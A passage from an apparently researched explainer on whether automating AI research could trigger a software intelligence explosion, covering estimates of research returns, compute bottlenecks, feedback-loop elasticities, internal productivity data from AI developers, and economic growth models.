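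He then asks how much research work lies beyond a given horizon. In his fit to METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. The human share falls about 3.2-fold a year. With σ at 0.61, that decline raises the ceiling on research about 19-fold a year, or 4.3 doublings. Dividing 4.3 by the 1.24 doublings of staff gives capability returns of 3.45.

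Every one of these inputs is uncertain, so he ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| | Main estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, so those simulations produce an explosion. In 37%, only slow efficiency growth prevents an explosion, and in 7% only slow capability growth does. Neither condition holds in the other 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

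He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model explodes, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. No simulations explode in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% do in the fifth with the fastest.

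### How far can one trust the estimates?

The efficiency figure combines four very different estimates. The yearly fall in running costs described earlier, here put at 3.2-fold, gets half the weight and would by itself give returns of 1.36. The lowest estimate, from Gundlach and colleagues' work on known inventions, counts only gains that don't depend on larger training runs, and would by itself give returns of about 0.1.

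The low estimate deserves some attention because the model holds the stock of chips fixed. If most past efficiency gains appeared only because training runs kept growing, they would stop under that assumption. If distillation explains most of the fall in running costs, as Steven Byrnes argues, that fall also depended partly on teacher models that took ever more compute to train. Efficiency returns could then be well below 1.

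A different measure of research effort could shift the result in the opposite direction. Tadepalli measures effort by the number of staff at the leading companies, but research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year. If the companies' progress relied on everyone's ideas, that slower growth is the better measure, and efficiency returns would be about 4.4. Counting experimental compute as a research input would instead lower them to 0.8.

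The capability returns estimate of 3.45 depends on how quickly work shifts to AI as the horizon grows. That rate is based on just 15 METR tasks, the ones measured as taking people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can last for months. Fitting the curve to all tasks over one hour instead would lower the estimate to about 1.4.

The model also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Length is a poor guide to difficulty in some parts of research. Choosing the next experiment may take an experienced researcher five minutes, and AI systems still seem to be worse at this than at many jobs that take a day. If AI remains unable to do a few short tasks like this, the human share will stop shrinking however long the horizon gets.

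Nobody has measured σ for AI and human researchers. The value of 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation in the whole economy, and rests on evidence about how machines replace workers in general. The lack of a direct measurement matters less than it might, because capability returns are still about 2.7 with Benjamin Jones's value of 0.5 and about 1.35 with σ at 0.

Two other choices in the model affect what counts as an explosion. The model treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a more efficient worker on that task, so quality and quantity are still interchangeable within a task. It also assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, so it can't show what would happen if AI took over the last of them.

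Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should focus on slowing efficiency progress. At his main estimate, cutting efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough. At the top of his interval, the cut would have to be about 60%, so 6% is not a safe target.

### Can experiments become the bottleneck?

Cunningham and colleagues list other inputs besides human labour that could hold back self-improvement: data, compute for training, compute for running AI researchers, and compute for their experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so a company could meet both of his conditions and still have millions of AI researchers who spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on.

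Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute. They collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are substitutes.

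They treated all research compute alike and estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When the relative price of compute fell by 1%, compute per researcher rose by about 2.6%. On this estimate, plenty of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, and an explosion would require only that r be above 1.

Their other estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. A useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the biggest models, and the cost of such an experiment rose faster than pay. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments, or the reverse, wouldn't speed up research. With a fixed supply of experiments, an explosion would then require a negative β, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly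 implausible.

The disagreement comes from the choice of input, and the data aren't good enough to settle it. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of their training compute, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version that counts experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that this estimate could therefore be badly wrong. They also had to estimate some of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

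Even if σ is below 1, research can speed up a lot before it hits the ceiling. Tom Davidson's forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case where σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With σ at 0.5 and equal weight on researchers and compute, the same supply would only double the speed.

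Better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training a model of a given capability takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. The supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of AI researchers, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1. This doesn't help if researchers learn only from experiments close to the size of the largest training run, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of those. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. It isn't clear that experiments do have to grow that way.

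### Do better researchers need fewer experiments?

A common reply to the bottleneck argument is that good researchers waste less compute. They choose more promising experiments, design them better and try ideas on small models first. Andrej Karpathy's agent tried about 35 changes for each one that worked, so a system that already knew which ones to try would have needed about a thirty-fifth of the runs.

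But 35-fold is the most that better choices could save there. Once every experiment is worth running, choosing well can't save any more compute, so this is a level effect. It could still matter, since a 35-fold increase in useful experiments would match years of growth in chips.

Using smaller experiments leaves more room for improvement. If a company can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, the compute for one full-size run is enough for a thousand experiments. Human researchers already work this way, and a constant advantage doesn't change whether an explosion happens. For smaller experiments to change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

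The history of the Transformer partly supports the reply. Small tests would have badly underestimated its advantage over the LSTM, but they would still have shown that it was better. Researchers would be much more likely to miss an idea that helps only at large scale. The reply also depends on AI systems getting better at judging what to try.

Better statistics on past research may not settle the question. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that existing estimates depend too much on poor data and on an equation economists designed for slow growth. Taken literally, the equation implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time.

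They also estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. If σ between compute and researchers is 1, more AI labour then raises research effort only a third as much as it would without any bottleneck. Their estimate of r for language models falls from 1.89 to about 0.6, and all of their other estimates fall below 1 too.

Ho and Whitfill therefore propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. If those with small budgets did nearly as well, compute would be less of a bottleneck than in the worst case. Ho and Whitfill also want to measure how often methods that work in small models carry over to large ones, and how much of past software progress came from better data.

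Such experiments would clearly improve on 27 observations from four companies. But testing a method at the scale of the largest training runs takes about as much compute as one of those runs, so only a few companies could do it. A reader of their post doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine learning research. He would rather study what stops AI from automating particular research tasks, such as its limited ability to keep learning on the job.

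## Is the feedback loop strong enough today?

The feedback loop is probably not strong enough yet. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it has a little over half the strength it needs for self-sustaining acceleration. But the loop seems to be getting stronger, and changing a single uncertain input within its plausible range would put the estimate over the threshold. Estimates of r from earlier software research don't settle the question either, because most are so close to 1 that the true value could be on the other side.

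### Estimating r from past progress

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates for a long time, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. For example, the compute needed to train image-recognition software halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of researchers doubled about every 13 months. That makes r about 13 ÷ 9, or 1.4.

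This shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other can go badly wrong. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows this with the chess program Stockfish. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran on proposed changes grew 23% a year, which gives an r of 2.4. But much of the improvement came in a jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network. A statistical model that allows for jumps, and for growth that hasn't settled down yet, gives an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This lower estimate suggests that progress would fizzle out, although the shortcut suggests an explosion from the same data.

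For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one overall growth figure per field. They combined each figure with a very broad initial assumption about r to get the estimates below. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
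| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and that estimate is shaky. Its doubling time combines the usual two-year doubling for hardware with another paper's remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. None of the four fields is language models, and the estimates for all of them measure research effort by the number of people who published papers on the subject, many of whom probably never worked on the most efficient programs.

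More data wouldn't necessarily help. Erdil and colleagues had yearly figures for the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014, but TFP and the number of researchers rose so closely together that the data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They couldn't even rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on TFP. They did find an effect for Stockfish, but developers may have run more tests because the program was improving, rather than the other way round. The research equation is therefore less well supported than its popularity suggests.

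### From image recognition to AI research

The best-known case that r is high enough is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, published by the research organisation Forethought. It treats the estimate for computer vision as the most relevant. Eth and Davidson argue that efficiency alone understates progress, because better training methods also produce more capable models, which should be better researchers. But they concede that the vision figure measures the cost of training a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can use depends on the cost of running a model. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports that Eth and Davidson consider 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range for r, after allowing for limits on experiments.

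Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the same estimate and adjust it in steps:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Hardware stops growing, so there are no new scales at which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
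| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

These steps involve a lot of judgement. In the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling training efficiency is as useful as doubling the number of AI workers twice. They chose "twice" as a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With 1.7, r would have been 1.0, and with 2.5 it would have been 1.5. Without the adjustment, it would have been 0.6.

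Davidson and Houlden's reduction for experiments is also fairly small. They justify this by arguing that companies can't run more of the most informative experiments today than they could a few years ago, because those experiments have grown along with the largest models. Ho and Whitfill cut r by two thirds for the same bottleneck. A cut that large would have brought Davidson and Houlden's estimate down to about 0.5. Their own range of 0.4 to 3.6 is about as inconclusive as Tadepalli's simulations, 49% of which exploded.

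### Three elasticities that must multiply to more than 1

Those estimates concern a future in which AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a test that works now, while AI is still helping people. In their model, progress in efficiency sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity. Suppose a company makes its algorithms 1% more efficient. The last term gives how much more capable its models become, the middle term gives how much more research those models make possible, and the return to research gives how much further that research raises efficiency. If efficiency rises by more than another 1%, each improvement leads to a bigger one.

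As before, r is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and compute for experiments.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. Historically, each doubling of effective compute has added about 4.5 points. They treat capability as the exponential of the index, so this corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 (4.5 divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2). They assume that a gain in efficiency raises capability as much as an equal increase in training compute.

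There is almost no evidence on the remaining factor, the effect of capability on research effort. For the product to exceed 1, this elasticity must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

Thinking in doublings gives the same threshold. When r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. Progress therefore keeps its pace only if the 4.5 points gained from one doubling also double research effort before the next. That is roughly 15% per point, or closer to 17% with compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

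To see how close companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent. It wasn't clear at the time that AI made engineers any more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's researchers have since reported that they get about four times as much done with AI as without it. That gain is about 9% a point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. To reach the threshold, the gain would have had to be nearly 12-fold.

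At 9% a point, the three elasticities multiply to about 0.56, which is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. But if a company permanently increased its research effort by 1% by hiring people, efficiency would eventually rise by 2.3% instead of 1%, because the first 1% gain leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Published estimates range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows the product for different rates of improvement, assuming research effort has tripled each year.

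| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Product with a 4-fold uplift | Product with a 2-fold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guessed for all of training, a 4-fold uplift would already make the feedback loop strong enough. This makes it hard to be confident either that an explosion has begun or that it hasn't.

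The 6.5 could also be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because many algorithmic improvements may help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out, however, that researchers may have found so many improvements of this kind because they expected to have more chips every year. A company stuck with the same chips would have more reason to look for methods that work in small training runs, as university laboratories already do, but nobody knows how many it would find.

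### Is the uplift really fourfold?

The 4-fold figure comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Some respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, people reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. A 2-fold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

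Even an accurate figure for people's output would overstate the effect on research, because research also depends on compute. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and the elasticity of substitution is 1, making staff four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% for each of the 16 points. The calculation also mixes two models, because the poll was about Mythos Preview but the 16 points are the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

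However, an average over 16 points is weak evidence of the return on the most recent ones. Early gains in capability may barely have helped with research, since a model that writes slightly better sentences still can't run an experiment. Suppose the first 8 points raised productivity by 17% in total and the last 8 raised it 3.4-fold. The total gain would still be 4-fold, but the return on recent points would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has probably been rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

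OpenAI's use of compute suggests the same. In July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It probably wouldn't have done this if it thought the models were useless. But it didn't give the starting share, and if that was 0.01%, the share is still only 1%. The extra compute also counts as research effort. If efficiency gains didn't speed up to match, the return to research has fallen, which would offset some of the benefit of better models.

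If the 9% figure is right, algorithmic progress should be getting visibly faster. The most capable models have been gaining about 15 ECI points a year, so at 9% a point, AI alone would be making research effort almost four times as large every year. But developers publish so little about the compute behind their recent models that outsiders can't tell whether progress is speeding up. In a note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

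### Faster AI research without better AI for everyone else

The discussion so far has treated capability as a single quantity, but an AI system could get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help to improve algorithms narrow capabilities, and those that matter in the rest of the economy broad capabilities. Only narrow capabilities enter the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in efficiency. A system could speed up its own development by writing ever faster training code, even if it remained mediocre at legal work.

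Whether broad capabilities also improve at an accelerating rate depends on how much each gain in efficiency adds to them. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 20% less time than the one before. If each doubling adds only half as much broad capability as the last, broad progress slows down even though algorithms are improving faster. If each adds 90% as much as the last, broad progress speeds up, because the gains shrink more slowly than the time between them.

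Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mostly in work that a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and some chemistry. A company may run short of good training data for other kinds of work. Narrow and broad capabilities aren't completely separate, though. A narrow system optimized only to raise a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn new jobs from a few examples, which would help almost everywhere.

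This distinction makes a software explosion harder to detect from outside. Customers might notice little change in the models they use while the developer's internal research was accelerating. Benchmark scores, by contrast, could rise quickly without much change in most people's work, because benchmarks favour questions with checkable answers.

### How far and how fast would an explosion go?

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company then has 900 times as much research labour but no additional chips. They estimate that software would at first improve about 8 times as fast as it did in the early 2020s, with a range of 2 to 32.

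They arrived at this figure by comparing several rough methods. A survey of five researchers implied a speed-up of 10-fold or 28-fold, depending on whether the question was about the total or about separate sources of gain. A simple growth model gave 15-fold. They chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

The simulation also limits how good software can get. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to do all this research takes 10^28 operations to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24. Learning as efficiently as people do would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient. They expect AI could go further, because people spend little of their lives studying their own field and rarely get ideal teaching material. In total, they guess efficiency could improve by 6 to 16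 factors of ten. As software approaches the limit, r falls to zero.

The results are in years of progress at the recent pace, including progress from extra chips:

| Amount of progress | Chance it happens within one year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. The model leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would speed up progress, and pauses for safety checks, which would slow it down.

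Much of the predicted speed comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software has to improve 6 times as fast to deliver three years of overall progress in one. An initial 8-fold speed-up would be enough even if progress never accelerated further. With r fixed at 0.8 and their other middle values, progress would slow from the start, but the first year would still bring about 2.4 years' worth. A company could therefore progress unusually fast for a year without self-sustaining acceleration, if AI really could replace all of its researchers so cheaply.

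*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicts a faster explosion. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, its median forecast amounts to six years of progress in eight months. Their own model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that. The *AI 2027* forecast relies less on estimates of r and more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without help from AI.

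Forethought has also considered what happens if AI improves hardware. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops and estimate the chance that each could sustain an acceleration once AI does all the work involved:

| Loop | Estimated r | Chance of acceleration by itself | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Better chip designs | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
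| More chips, made by robots | well above 1 | 80% | 90% |

For chip design, they use past progress to estimate an r of about 4, then lower it somewhat because experts think current chips are approaching physical limits. They give this loop a probability of only 65% even though its estimated r is far above the threshold, which shows how little they trust the estimate. The case for the production loop is simpler. Twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and chip factories, and any improvement in the robots would push r above 1, though scarce materials could lower it again.

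Loops can also work together when none is strong enough alone. In Davidson and colleagues' model, the loops' values of r add up, so a software loop with an r of 0.7 and a chip-design loop with an r of 0.6 would together be enough. But the loops could all fail for the same reason, for example if more intelligence didn't help much with research.

These probabilities ignore regulation and public opposition, which are already significant obstacles for hardware. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

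Other forecasts are hard to compare because they cover different events. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. His forecast could come true without any acceleration if the model did the job no faster than people do now.

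### Has progress already sped up?

AI progress has sped up on some measures. Anthropic says that the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But this alone isn't evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because developers were also hiring more researchers and using far more compute. Showing that the feedback loop was responsible would require subtracting the effects of those inputs, and the figures needed to do that aren't public.

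The evidence from inside companies is mostly about how much work gets done. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity. AI often writes longer code than necessary, and a change that makes a program shorter and faster can be worth more than a thousand new lines.

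Some of the extra work also wouldn't have been worth doing without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would never have assigned someone to the job for that long, so it didn't gain four years of research. The fixes were worth having, but people had put them off because other work mattered more.

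Anthropic has also run into the bottlenecks that the growth models predict. Its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, so the company now has another copy of Claude check every proposed change. A test on past changes suggested that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier website failures. Employees also come up with more ideas and start more projects than the company can pursue. Better automated review could remove part of the delay.

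Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish data that would help measure the feedback loop more directly: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, but such a survey would cost much less than a randomised experiment and could be repeated with every new model.

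## How soon would faster AI progress show in economic output?

Economic output would probably respond years later than AI capability, but estimates of the delay vary between economic models. In one model, growth becomes explosive within six years of AI taking over all software research. In another, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. The models differ mostly in how quickly machines take over work outside AI research, and in how much the work left to people holds back everything else.

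### From computing power to automated work

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to all of it. Cognitive work here means anything people do with their brains, including the thinking parts of a plumber's job. World output was about $100 trillion a year and workers received about half of it, so automating a fifth of their work would add roughly $10 trillion a year.

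His best guess was that the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the less capable one, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. If the effective compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold every two years, developers would cover that gap in eight years. A more careful treatment of investment raised his estimate to 12 years, and letting AI help with software, hardware and the rest of the economy cut it to five.

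Finally, he ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median time fell to about three years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. In a tenth of the runs, it was less than ten months, and in another tenth, it was more than 12 years.

These estimates describe what AI could do, which may be very different from what firms use it for. Davidson counts a task as automatable once automating it would be profitable and firms could reorganise for it within a year if they made it a priority. His model leaves out delays in deploying AI. When he adjusted the results by eye, partly to allow for such delays, his median stayed at three years, but he put a 10% chance on more than 20. The model is therefore a better guide to AI capability than to when output would rise.

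Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes some of the missing delays. One part of the model converts spending on chips and research into effective compute. Another determines which tasks AI can do with that compute and how many "digital workers" it can supply for them. The last part calculates total output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Expanding quickly is expensive in this model, so data centre construction lags behind a sudden rise in the value of AI.

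GATE assumes that one benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions and, by default, knows the future. Real investors don't know whether the next training run will pay off, and a company can't collect all the benefits of its own research, so the default settings probably make investment happen too early. Users can switch on corrections for both problems, and can choose whether displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or all stop working.

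Because users set the inputs, GATE produces scenarios rather than a single forecast. In the model, tasks differ only in how much compute they need. This is a serious simplification, since a system that can write a contract may be far from able to repair a roof.

### When output pays for more research

The software loop discussed earlier runs on a fixed stock of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects this loop to the rest of the economy in two ways. Research in one sector can help research in another. For example, better software helps engineers design chips that can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

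A simplified version shows how the second kind works. Suppose a 1% gain in software efficiency raises output by e%, and the stock of chips grows as fast as output because companies always spend the same share of output on them. The number of AI researchers then rises by (1 + e)%, and the condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to

r × (1 + e) > 1

With r at 0.8, which is too low on a fixed stock of chips, e only has to be above 0.25.

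But e is unlikely to reach 0.25 while AI does little of the economy's work. If AI does 5% of production, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, then e is only about 0.05. The extra output would then be enough only if r were already above 0.95. So either AI must do much more of the work, or research in each sector must help research in the others enough to make up the shortfall.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth goes to infinity within six years. As with the earlier models that diverge, the date of infinity isn't a forecast. The six years would start only once AI can do all software research, which it can't yet.

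Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. An economist who expects strong bottlenecks and slow automation can therefore accept this mathematical result and still expect modest growth.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect slow automation because they calibrate their model to history. In their model, a person or a machine can do each task, but doing more of one task can't make up for neglecting another. A task that limits all the others is called a weak link. Charles Jones said in a 2026 talk that because software makes up about 2% of US output, an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

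This assumes that the extra software does only what software does now. The gain could be far larger if it also took over tasks from people, as Jones and Tonetti's study of the past suggests. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept getting better at the old ones, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

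The gain from automating a task comes after the switch to a machine, as the machine gets cheaper. Suppose a company moves its payroll from a clerk to a machine when both cost $100 a month. Its costs don't change that day. But if the machine gets 3% cheaper every year and the clerk doesn't, the same work costs about $54 a month after 20 years.

These results depend on knowing which tasks machines took over each year. The paper used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find this out, and calls the measurement "heroic". The figures are also provisional. In February, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* put the advantage of machines at 5 points a year or more, though for a slightly different comparison.

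In the model's projections, ideas speed up automation, automation raises output, and output pays for more ideas. Growth speeds up for at least 50 years whether the model is based on American business as a whole or on the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast. If it is based on American business as a whole, growth is still only 2.5% a year in 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links.

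*weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in his fastest scenario. Its author expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey objects that hardly anything in the model is specific to AI. He makes five points:

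- Firms have good reason to aim research at whatever is holding them back, but in the model new ideas help with all tasks.
- The model has a single stock of ideas, so AI research can't speed itself up separately from research on, say, farming.
- Forty years of data may be a poor guide if AI changes how well research works.
- Developers can add digital workers much faster than the human workforce grows.
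- Machines may make people better at the bottleneck tasks as well as replacing them elsewhere.

Coey was writing about an earlier version, but most of the criticism still applies. The point about the single stock of ideas seems the strongest, because a separate software loop drives the result Davidson and his co-authors get. The objection about old data is weaker against the computer-industry scenario, which already assumes a sharp break with the past. Directing research at bottlenecks would help, though some of them, such as planning permission, have little to do with technology. Coey admits that suggesting improvements is much easier than building a better model.

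### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production raises growth more reliably than automating research does. Automated research can still run into limits, such as experiments that have to happen one after another. But if machines can do all the work of making more machines, their number can keep growing even without new inventions.

How fast a fully automated economy grows depends on how much it invests. Suppose each machine produces enough in a year to build half of another one, the economy reinvests 56% of its output, and 10% of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 0.56 × 50% − 10%, or 18% a year. These are the values behind a well-known full-automation scenario by Korinek and Suh, according to *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026). If the economy reinvested only 25% of its output, the stock would grow by 2.5%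 a year. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth, although high returns would give people a strong reason to invest more.

If the machines also improve each year, growth accelerates. Limited land and raw materials could prevent this acceleration, but growth could still be very fast. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a fixed supply of land, the growth rate is the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that doesn't go to machines. With technical progress of 1% a year and machines receiving a third of income, growth is 1.5% a year. If automation raised their share to 95% and landowners received the rest, growth would be 20% a year.

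They think natural resources are unlikely to impose a hard limit soon, because resources account for less than 5% of income and human energy use is less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. They also note that full automation can eventually become profitable even if robots don't improve. If a robot that can do any job stays the same price while wages keep rising, firms will buy it at some point.

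This kind of growth can rely on known techniques, because it mostly consists of making more copies of existing machines. But it requires robots that can mine, build and repair as well as think, and nobody has those yet.

The models' results are hard to compare because they start the clock at different points:

| Model | What it measures | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it | Median of 3 years | Leaves out deployment delays |
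| *GATE* | Output, investment and automation over time | Depends on the user's settings | A planner invests for everyone |
| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | Time to infinite growth once AI does all software research | Under 6 years | Other sectors are already 5% automated |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy | Growth rate in 2075 | 2.5% a year | Automation follows past patterns |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Date of infinite income | About 2060 | The whole economy changes like computing |
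| Trammell and Korinek | Long-run growth with land fixed | More than 10 times the old rate | Machines can do all production |

The two 2026 models differ in how much automation an explosion needs. Davidson and colleagues' model produces one with full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere, while Jones and Tonetti's produces one only when machines take over the last weak links. AI benchmarks can't settle this disagreement because they don't measure how much the remaining human work limits output.

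### Why firms take longer than AI developers

A research lag is the time needed to find a technique and get it to work, and an adoption lag is the time from then until the technique is widely used. AI developers have unusually short adoption lags. They can use a new model in their own research within days of training it because they already have the chips and staff who understand the model. A hospital would have to connect the same model to patient records, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators, and a carmaker may have to buy new robots.

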